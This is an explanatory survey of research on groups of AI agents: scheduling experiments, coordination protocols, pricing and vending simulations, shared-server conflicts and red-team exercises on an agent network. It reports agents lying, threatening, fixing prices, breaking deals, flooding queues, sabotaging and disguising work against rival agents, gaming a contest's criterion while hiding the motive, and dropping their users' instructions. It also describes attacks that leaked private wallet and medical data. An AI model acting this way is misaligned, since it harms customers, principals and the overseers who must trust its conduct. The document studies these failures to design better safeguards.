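Trust scores that never change are especially easy to exploit. One version of the defence in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) scores each agent on warm-up questions and then freezes the score, so an attacker only has to behave well until the warm-up ends. If scores can change, an agent with a bad record can try to return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Verified identities make this harder.

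Zhang and colleagues' system examines each new answer as well as the agent's record, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Under attack, it solved 61.95% of mathematics problems, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative, and beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack settings. The operator has to know which model each agent uses, which may be difficult when the agents belong to other firms. The system also rates an answer partly by how many other agents agree with it, so a correct agent that disagrees with the rest starts at a disadvantage.

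## What happens when coordination rules leave something unsaid?

Many groups of agents have to coordinate without even a rule for how many votes settle a matter. They get a goal and a way to exchange messages, and must work out for themselves who speaks when, what counts as agreement and when to stop. The refund desk's rule sheet also has a gap, since it requires three approvals out of five but doesn't say how long to wait for a missing vote. Such a gap may go unnoticed until two agents fill it differently or an attacker exploits it.

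### The scheduling experiments

In the University of Washington study *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents arrange meetings. Each agent worked for a different person and had access to that person's calendar. In one scenario, up to seven students each wanted half an hour alone with a busy professor. In the other, the professor needed a half-hour staff meeting with up to seven teaching assistants, whose courses left few free times in common. A single agent with access to all the calendars could have solved either problem. The agents' instructions covered their goals, calendars and messaging tools, but not how to conduct the conversation.

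All agents ran on GPT-5.4 in one configuration, while in the other a single agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers tested groups of one, three, five and seven students or assistants, with ten runs per condition. An honest group succeeded if everyone agreed on the meeting times and kept their earlier commitments.

### Failures among honest agents

One student agent and one professor agent, both running GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange a single meeting, when a few would have been enough. After booking, they kept sending pleasantries and acknowledgements because nothing indicated that the conversation was over. They booked the meeting in all ten runs, so the success rate alone would not have shown the wasted messages.

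When several students asked at once, the professor's agent typically gave out slots in the order requests arrived and turned later students away, although moving an earlier booking would have made room. With five students and a separate context for each conversation, both configurations succeeded in only 60% of runs.

For the staff meeting, success depended heavily on how the agents exchanged messages. Chugh and colleagues compared private conversations that each agent handled in isolation, private conversations that each agent could see together, and a group channel that delivered every message to everyone in the same order:

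| Messaging arrangement | 3 assistants, all GPT-5.4 | 3 assistants, with Opus | 5 assistants, all GPT-5.4 | 5 assistants, with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, handled in isolation | 50% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Private, seen together | 70% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Group channel | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

With seven assistants, letting each one see all its conversations together raised the success rate of the groups with Opus from 0% to 90%. Opus tended to begin by asking everyone when they were free, but without that combined view it couldn't put together answers from separate conversations. In some runs the assistants never reached agreement, and in others they booked different times for the same meeting. GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time straight away, which worked if it happened to suit everyone.

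Seeing everything together also caused new mistakes. In the student scenario, Opus sent students updates about other students' meetings, and some students' agents changed an existing appointment that they mistook for the one with the professor.

With five assistants, the group channel cut the average number of messages from 237 to 10 in the all-GPT groups and from 204 to 46 in the groups with Opus. However, the agents talked over one another. The channel put messages in order, but an agent could still be writing a reply when the next message arrived. Suppose Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday. Alice switches to Wednesday, but while she is writing, Cara accepts Tuesday, so they still disagree.

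Ten runs are enough to show that the jump from 0% to 90% was not luck, but not enough to show whether the group channel was worse for Opus than private conversations seen together, since 80% and 90% differ by a single run.

### What a faulty agent can do with a gap

Chugh and colleagues then replaced one honest agent with a staller, which answered promptly but always had an excuse for why its principal couldn't attend. The task didn't specify how many assistants had to be present or who could postpone the meeting, so the staller had no rule to break. On the group channel, meetings became much rarer:

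| Assistants | All GPT-5.4: honest | All GPT-5.4: one staller | With Opus: honest | With Opus: one staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because runs with a staller counted as successful only if the group booked a time that an honest agent had proposed, a different test from the one used in the other runs. The staller's effect was less consistent in private conversations, where all-GPT groups with five assistants booked a meeting in half of the runs whether or not a staller was present.

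The professor's agent failed differently depending on its model. GPT-5.4 often booked a meeting with the available assistants and then cancelled it when the staller objected. Opus often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide, which is a stalled escalation. In successful runs, the agent booked the meeting before asking the professor whether to postpone it.

Other attacks relied on pressure or lies. In one, a student's agent threatened to report the professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent dropped an earlier commitment. Pressure of this kind worked in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 alone and 10% in the configuration with Opus. In another attack, an agent falsely told its counterpart that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled. GPT-5.4 agents accepted this claim as enough authority to change the calendar in every run, whether the victim was the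 student or the professor. In the Opus configuration, the lie worked in 20% to 30% of runs. Some agents acted on it even after recognising that nobody had verified it.

The models refused direct requests to deceive, but this gave little protection because a dishonest principal could state the falsehood as a fact, and the agent would pass it on. The researchers had refined their attacks on GPT-5.4, so the lower rates with Opus may be partly because the attacks were less suited to it.

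Another attack used only questions that looked harmless. Five students' agents each asked when the professor was free on a different weekday, so that together they could reconstruct the professor's week. The professor's agent named the professor's commitments in every run, although the students' agents often made mistakes when combining the answers.

With ten runs, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the results don't show that Opus resists social pressure better. The result for the lie that worked in all ten runs is firmer, since the lie's true success rate is very likely above 69%.

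### A contract for the staff meeting

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It would verify identities, put messages in order, filter out invalid ones, apply shared norms, and support investigations and penalties afterwards. For important tasks, the norms would take the form of a contract, meaning a formal protocol that specifies who may speak next and about what, what settles the matter, and who may postpone it. The filter could then reject any message the contract doesn't allow at that point.

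For a staff meeting with five assistants, such a contract might read as follows (the example and its numbers are invented):

1. The professor's agent asks once for free times, and each assistant's agent has a day to answer once.
2. The professor's agent proposes a time, and each assistant's agent has a day to accept or decline. Silence counts as declining.
3. Four acceptances settle the time, and the professor's agent announces it.
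4. After three failed proposals, the professor's agent passes the decision to the professor.
5. Only the professor may postpone or cancel, and the conversation ends with the announcement or the handover to the professor.

The main safety and liveness properties are then:

- Safety: G (agents book a time → four assistants accepted it)
- Liveness: G (professor requests a meeting → F (agents book a time or pass the decision to the professor))

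A model checker is a program that explores every order in which the participants could act, and it can test both properties before any agent runs. It treats each reply as a free choice between accepting, declining and staying silent, so nobody has to predict what a language model will write. If the designer had left out the deadline in the second rule, the checker would find a sequence of steps in which the group waits forever.

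One stalling assistant can't block a time that suits the other four, but two can do so until the third proposal fails. On a group channel, the whole procedure takes at most 25 messages: one request, five answers, three rounds of one proposal and five replies, and one closing message. The procedure still depends on the professor's agent to finish, because no other agent may propose a time if it stops working.

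The contract can't distinguish an excuse from a real conflict, so an assistant who really can't attend may miss the meeting. Adding a rule that only an organiser may cancel a meeting would stop the false cancellations, if the agents can verify who the organiser is.

### Evidence from similar protocols

Chugh and colleagues did not test their contracts, but *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested similar protocols on tasks such as software development and laboratory work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol for each of 48 tasks, and a model checker searched it for deadlocks and other coordination faults. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, but only four of those for the 16 hardest tasks did. In a typical fault, a coordinating agent finished its work while another agent still had something to send it. Opus repaired every faulty protocol within four attempts, using the steps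 that led to each fault.

Agents running on GPT-5-mini then carried out the tasks under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Met every objective | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| Protocol in the agents' instructions | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Protocol plus a monitor that blocks undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Mediator that manages all coordination | 44.7% | 4.5% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A contract that prescribes every step may therefore stop agents from finishing their work. One comparison measures the value of checking a protocol. With the monitor in place throughout, 31.1% of runs got stuck under protocols that had failed the check, compared with 14.1% under those that had passed. The free-chat groups' poor results don't measure this value, because those groups also lacked the locks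 and other coordination tools.

Xia and colleagues check for deadlock but not for liveness in general, because some legitimate procedures have no fixed end. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting drafts. The staff-meeting contract avoids this by limiting the number of proposals.

A designer can also rule out deadlock from the start. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) developed a language for writing plans in which a named agent makes each choice. Their software turns the plan into a program for each agent and adds the messages that tell the other agents about each choice. They proved that these programs can't deadlock, whatever the language models produce. The proof doesn't cover whether the agents choose well or whether a loop ever ends.

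Whether agents keep to a contract also depends on what enforces it. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), an airline's agent had to obtain an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers at first refused to confirm and told the agent to get on with the job. When the rule was only in the instructions, GPT-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. Sikaroudi then withheld the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained a "yes", which by design reduced unconfirmed changes to zero. However, a keyword is weak evidence of consent, because the software would also accept "yes, but not that one".

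Haiku never broke the rule with cooperative customers. Even when agents were under pressure, a test that checked only the final booking would have missed most breaches. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had made an unconfirmed change.

### The 2025 taxonomy and later additions

Researchers had linked incomplete specifications to failures before the scheduling study. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures from 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 kinds, in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Design flaws, including poor specifications, were the largest group. Two repairs raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%. The agents in each system served a single principal, and the models are now old, so the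 proportions are weak evidence about current groups.

Later work subdivides some of these categories. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme with four kinds of failed handover: missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted content, and a receiver that lacks the necessary ability. Other failures fit the 2025 categories poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no category that cleanly matched a group of forecasting agents converging on a midpoint. Chugh and colleagues added agents with different principals and agents that deliberately obstruct the rest.

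Lists of failures drawn only from failed runs can mislead. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several causes, but it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The endless acknowledgements in the scheduling study also occurred in successful runs. To find out which habits cause failure, a tester has to compare failed runs with successful ones.

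### Will better models fill the gaps themselves?

People often coordinate well without written rules, and capable agents might learn to do the same. *Sanzaru* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It tests teams of three agents that have to defuse simulated bombs, with the necessary information split between them. Weaker teams often lose because they never establish a shared code, while stronger teams more often establish one and fail later, for instance through faulty reasoning. Splitting the information still lowered the success rate, from 90% for a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent with all the information to 41% for a team of three.

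Coordination doesn't improve steadily with a model's general ability. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared memory without telling them to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.4 both coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds, while Claude Sonnet 5 coordinated in only 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none.

A capable agent may also assume an agreement that nobody made. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one player knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. It can signal with a light, whose meaning the players never agreed on, or remove a wall so that its partner can see the pet. Removing the wall is the better choice with an unknown partner. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean "cat", which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. The much smaller Qwen3-14B removed the wall. GPT-5.6 Sol removed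 it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned more. Agents that belong to different people will often run on different models, so a convention that works between copies of one model may fail between them.

Chugh and colleagues also expect dishonest agents to improve along with honest ones. Cemri and colleagues had already conjectured that better models alone would not be enough. The most persuasive reason to believe this is that some of the missing decisions belong to the principals. No agent, however capable, can tell from five calendars whether the professor is willing to hold the meeting with only four assistants. It can choose a sensible default, such as booking first and asking afterwards, but another person's agent may choose a different one. Better models may well learn to stop thanking each other without a rule, but the people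 the agents work for still have to decide the quorum, the deadline and the right to postpone.

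## What happens to the rules when agents compete?

Even a complete set of rules can fail if agents gain by breaking them. In the scheduling study, the honest agents shared the goal of arranging a meeting and mainly lacked a procedure for doing so. Agents that compete for sales or share a scarce resource have conflicting interests, so they may break a rule they fully understand.

### Social dilemmas

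In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each have a reason to betray the other. Competition over prices can have the same structure. Suppose agents A and B sell the same drink, which costs them $1.50 a bottle, and have agreed to charge $2.50. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Each agent can keep to the agreement or cut its price to $2.10. Their daily profits are then:

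| | B charges $2.50 | B charges $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.50** | A $50, B $50 | A $0, B $60 |
| **A charges $2.10** | A $60, B $0 | A $30, B $30 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by cutting its price, and the same is true of B. If both cut, each earns $30 instead of $50.

The agreement can survive if the two expect to keep competing. Suppose each plans to charge $2.10 forever once either has cut its price. Cutting then gains $10 today but costs $20 on every later day. If *δ* is the probability that the market opens for another day, keeping the agreement pays when

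- 50 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 60 + 30*δ* / (1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3.

Penalties can also keep agents to an agreement. The most an agent can gain by breaking this one while the other complies is $10 a day, which is the agreement's exploitability for that agent. If both agents are complying, an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) above $10 keeps them complying. But once one agent has cut its price, the other gains $30 by doing the same, so restoring a broken agreement takes a larger penalty than preserving one.

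Customers pay 40 cents more per bottle under this agreement, so whoever runs the market should want it to fail. When agents share a resource, the operator usually wants their agreement to hold. A tester therefore has to decide whose cooperation counts as success before measuring how much the agents cooperate.

The classic shared-resource experiment with language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number up to that limit. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. An agent that takes 20 gains an extra 10 tons immediately, but the lake starts the next month with 80 tons instead of 100, and all five agents share that loss. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer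 than 54% of runs. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because a tester can change one rule at a time.

### Price agreements between sellers

In August 2026, Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public price board.

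Banning private messages is therefore not enough to prevent high prices. The board also showed each seller immediately when a rival had undercut it, and quick detection makes a threat of retaliation credible. But equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. How far the price stays above cost is a better measure.

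Agents have formed cartels in auctions too. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors over eight rounds, although no prompt suggested it.

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to make and break deals. Each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and competes with the others for customers. The agents can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. In an early 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. The members came from three developers, so the cartel can't have depended on its members being copies of one model.

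The models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, GPT-5.5 accepted none, and Fable 5 still finished last.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

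Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it under the label of market stabilisation. It evidently recognised the rule, so asking a model only whether price-fixing is allowed would miss the problem. It also often justified its conduct by noting that nobody real would be hurt, so simulations may overstate how often it would collude in a real market.

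### Agreements that the parties break

A price agreement is a rule that its members have a reason to break. In a July 2026 Arena contest, the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting a TechCrunch article). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win every customer who compared prices.

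Vending Times (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the simulated year, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with the highest balance, about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 therefore broke the most agreements without finishing first, but a single contest isn't enough to tell whether breaking them helped or hurt.

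The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. An agent that breaks an agreed price floor lowers prices for customers, whereas one that takes payment and doesn't deliver cheats its partner. Even so, a company that relies on agents to keep agreements has reason to worry. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour, but good results on such an audit evidently don't guarantee that a model will keep agreements with its competitors.

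### Markets with buyers and sellers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) puts language models on both sides of the market, unlike the Arena, where the customers are part of the simulation. Some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. They search for partners, ask questions, negotiate and pay. With ideal search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for consumers, but they did much worse as the number of options grew.

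Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying faster gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A seller could exploit this without lying or breaking any rule, by answering before its rivals. If the market collected all offers until a deadline and then showed them in random order, replying early would give no advantage. However, buyers would wait longer, and a seller could still submit several offers under different names.

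Some sellers' agents tried to manipulate the buyers instead. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*: smaller models such as GPT-4o were very vulnerable to instructions hidden in messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

Huang and colleagues then looked for manipulations that people would be unlikely to think of. They reduced the market to one seller, who had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4, and one buyer, who had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. In 1,000 ordinary negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1, every outcome was within this range. Next, the researchers had a model generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 encyclopedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade. Some strategies relied on absurd claims, such as made-up technical limits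 on what the buyer could pay. Against these strategies, the seller sometimes accepted less than $4 a bean, which was worse for it than not selling.

A market operator can block such losses with a rule enforced by software, such as one that stops agents from selling below a minimum price set by their principals. Even an agent that believes a false story then can't sell for less. The rule doesn't prevent bad deals just above the minimum, though, and a seller with spoiling stock may have good reason to go lower.

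### The shared queue

When cooperation between sellers breaks down, price competition at least benefits customers, but when agents compete for places in a queue, almost everyone may lose. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

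Each agent was responding sensibly to the others. If a system picks from the waiting requests, an agent that asks more often is more likely to get a turn. But when every agent does the same, their relative chances don't change, and the system has to handle the extra requests. The refund desk's shared payment queue has the same weakness, because no rule limits how many entries an agent can make.

A better queue would give each agent one place, so repeated requests bring no advantage. The operator could also charge for each request or limit the number per minute. All three fixes depend on verified identities. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

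In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents stopped cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even though they could message one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's rewards. In a mixed group, some agents might keep cooperating long enough to respond to a few defections, but no agent is left to maintain the rule when all of them break it in the same round.

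### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also come into conflict without competing for profit. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model four hours to rewrite the same program on one server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and only one version could end up in use. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

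Each of the tested models soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing it. The agents sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and in some cases disguised what they were doing. Nobody had told them to fight, but they had powerful access to the server, an instruction to finish, and no rule about who owned the program or what to do if someone else was changing it.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

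| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out. |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part. |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out. |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful cases, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene.

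The 98% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 avoided harm. In some episodes, agents running on it or on the earlier Mythos Preview won by force, then reversed what they had done and negotiated. Someone who recorded only the final state would count these episodes as peaceful. On a real server, a ten-minute lockout may interrupt the service even if the agent later lifts it. More capable models can also do damage faster, and Anthropic found that the ability to settle conflicts didn't simply rise with general capability.

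A simple rule could have prevented much of the fighting. An agent would have to reserve a shared program before changing it, and if another agent already held the reservation, both would have to stop and ask their principals. Software would need to enforce this, because agents with full control of the server could remove an ordinary lock. Each reservation would also need a time limit, so that an agent that crashes doesn't block the others forever.

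### The agents' own tournament

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents invented their own rule, which was to test the competing versions and keep the one that performed best. In the episode Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust proposed an objective, measurable criterion and expected that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and handed over the program.

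The contest stopped the conflict, and the winning version may well have been the fastest. But speed was a convenient measure for the agent that suggested it. The users might have cared more about how easily their staff could maintain the program, and nobody asked them. To keep their agreement with the winner, the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions.

Everyone followed the agreed procedure, so a check for cheating would have found nothing wrong. The advantage came from choosing the criterion, much as a committee chair can influence a vote by deciding which options appear on the ballot. Principals could remove the advantage by fixing the criterion before they assign the languages. Otherwise, the agents could let someone with no stake choose it, or each propose a criterion and draw one at random. Even a random draw doesn't give the agents authority to abandon their instructions,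 so a human needs to approve both the contest and its result.

### Which rules change behaviour

A rule against collusion may have little effect unless it is enforced. *Institutional AI* (2026) tests this in a simulated market where firms can raise prices by jointly limiting production. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule against it, and a written prohibition in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. It fell to 5.6% of runs under a third arrangement, which published the penalties for colluding in advance, used software to apply them and kept a permanent record. The result depends on the software being able to recognise collusion, which is easier in a simulation with known costs than in a real market.

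Agents may also have to impose the penalties themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents choose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and a group whose members could not. The agents then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Some conventional models sustained high contributions, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, struggled to cooperate. An agent that punishes others gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the whole group, so an agent that calculates only its own return may leave punishing to others.

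Reputation also works better with some models than with others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents decide how much to give to others after learning how the recipients had behaved earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than GPT-4o agents. Letting agents spend their own resources to punish others improved the Claude agents' results further, but didn't help GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. All these models are old, but the differences between them are one more reason to retest a rule after changing models.

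A public record helps only if the operator wants the agents to cooperate. It can expose an agent that floods a queue, but in Anthropic's pricing game the public board helped the sellers keep their prices aligned. An operator might show customers the prices immediately and rival sellers only after a delay, although a seller could get round this by posing as a customer.

Assigning roles had little effect in Anthropic's test of a large shared project. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups were told only to work together, some were divided into prescribed teams, and some had one agent as chief executive. The games were poor under all three arrangements. The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.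 Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of its changes. The number of completed changes alone therefore doesn't show whether agents are cooperating or avoiding one another.

### Incentives, identical models and training

Agents may break or exploit rules because doing so pays, because they are so similar that they all make the same choice, or because their training has taught them to compete in this way. Each explanation calls for a different repair:

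| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Different payoffs | Penalties, fees or limits |
| Near-identical models | Mixing models or giving agents different information | A more varied group |
| Training | The same model trained differently | Retraining or another model |

Incentives clearly affect how agents behave. BusinessDay reports that the instructions for the single-player version of Vending-Bench told Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Incentives could also explain the cartel among models from three developers. But they can't alone explain why GPT-5.5 refused every proposal to fix prices when Opus 4.8, playing the same game, accepted some.

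Similarity could explain the simultaneous defections. In an early version of Anthropic's computer-game project, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. Still, similarity doesn't determine whether agents cooperate or defect. Suppose the two drink sellers run on the same model and make the same choice with probability *q*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice would expect

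- $50 × *q* if it keeps the agreed price, and
- $60 − $30 × *q* if it cuts it.

If an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, keeping the price looks better once *q* exceeds 0.75. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory considers only the effects its choice causes. It would cut the price at any value of *q*, because its choice doesn't change what the copy does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of which theory the models favour, partly because their preference may affect how future systems treat copies of themselves. A group of copies may therefore be either unusually cooperative or unusually prone to collapse.

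The best evidence for training comes from two versions of Claude Opus. Anthropic trained version 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this training unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic left it out of version 4.8, which behaved better in Vending-Bench but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Its best balance in the single-player test was $5,787, compared with $10,937 for version 4.7.

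Accounts differ on how complete the improvement was. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that lying, illegal cartels and threats disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often than earlier models. Andon Labs ran the test, so its account is more reliable. The two model versions may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

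Removing competitive training may not be enough, because other kinds of training can cause different problems. Anderson expects that agents trained only to cooperate may follow a group too readily, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face. Rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution could encourage it to hide its work from other agents or claim credit for theirs.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying each factor independently. Testers would run the same market with and without an enforced penalty, with copies of one model and with a mixture, and with versions of a model that differ only in whether they received competitive training. With six runs of each of the eight combinations, testers could compare 24 runs with 24 others for each factor. That would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 more than 80% of the time.

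The experimenters should record when agents break a rule as well as how often. If mixing models spreads the same number of defections over more rounds, similarity between models explains when agents defect but not why. If a penalty works only on models without competitive training, the effect of incentives depends on training, and changing the incentives or the training alone isn't a reliable fix. Outsiders can vary the penalty and the mix of models, but usually only a developer has two versions of a model that differ in a single part of their training.

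## What have red-team exercises on live groups of agents found?

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker against a working system and try whatever might break it, whereas researchers in a controlled experiment decide beforehand which factor to vary. Two red-team exercises in 2026 tested agents that ran around the clock, remembered earlier conversations and dealt with strangers as well as their own principals.

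### Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for a request. The agents posted on a public forum, exchanged private messages, arranged meetings, sent money and traded in a marketplace. They had been interacting for weeks by the time of the tests.

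The platform already had some governing rules. Agents voted one another's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and a cap limited their use of tools.

Any agent could look up another in a directory and send it a request. One attack exploited this with a message that spread by itself. The attacker sent it to one agent, which disclosed its principal's private wallet data, chose another agent and passed the message on. All six agents in the test group did the same. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their caps. By then it had caused over 100 calls to language models, which the victims' principals paid for. An agent that reaches its cap this way may have nothing left for its principal's work.

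Another attack exploited the reputation system, which treats votes and comments as independent judgements by different agents. The attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accuser wrote 108 of them, and others invented evidence against the target. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker posted nothing, so its reputation was never at risk. If the 30-minute wait had applied to comments as well as posts, the accuser would have needed more than two days to write its 108 comments.

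Careful agents check an unusual request with others before they comply, and the attacker exploited this habit too. It registered three agents with official-sounding names through the ordinary sign-up. All three wrote to each target about an invented audit, and each named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One, which had received all three messages within eight seconds, listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. This was a Sybil attack on an informal quorum. The refund desk would have the same weakness if an assessor checked a customer's story only with witnesses the customer had named. Some agents on the platform refused, including one that replied that several agents making the same claim did not prove they had authority.

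The fourth attack relied on agents treating a request as coming from whoever delivers it. The attacker gave an intermediary a made-up role as a helper for a new agent and told it to report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's words, so nothing the victim received pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the victim disclosed its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary passed them on. The intermediary had become a confused deputy, although the attacker exploited other agents' trust in it rather than a permission it held. Agents also forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals, so an attacker could use the same route to waste reviewers' attention.

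Microsoft Research says that nobody could reproduce these cases by testing agents in isolation. That is clearly true of the false accusation, which grew because dozens of agents reacted to one another. The claim is less convincing for the fake auditors, because a tester could send three scripted messages to a single agent and see whether it complies.

### Scores that attackers can move

On Microsoft's platform, an agent with a low score loses some of its tools, so a false accusation could disable its target as well as damage its reputation, although Microsoft Research doesn't report that this happened. Attackers may also want to raise a score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains such as Ethereum. Among Ethereum agents with a valid registration and a working service, 81% had received feedback that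 the study flagged as coming from Sybil accounts. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Scores were inflated most for the agents that looked most trustworthy, which customers are most likely to choose.

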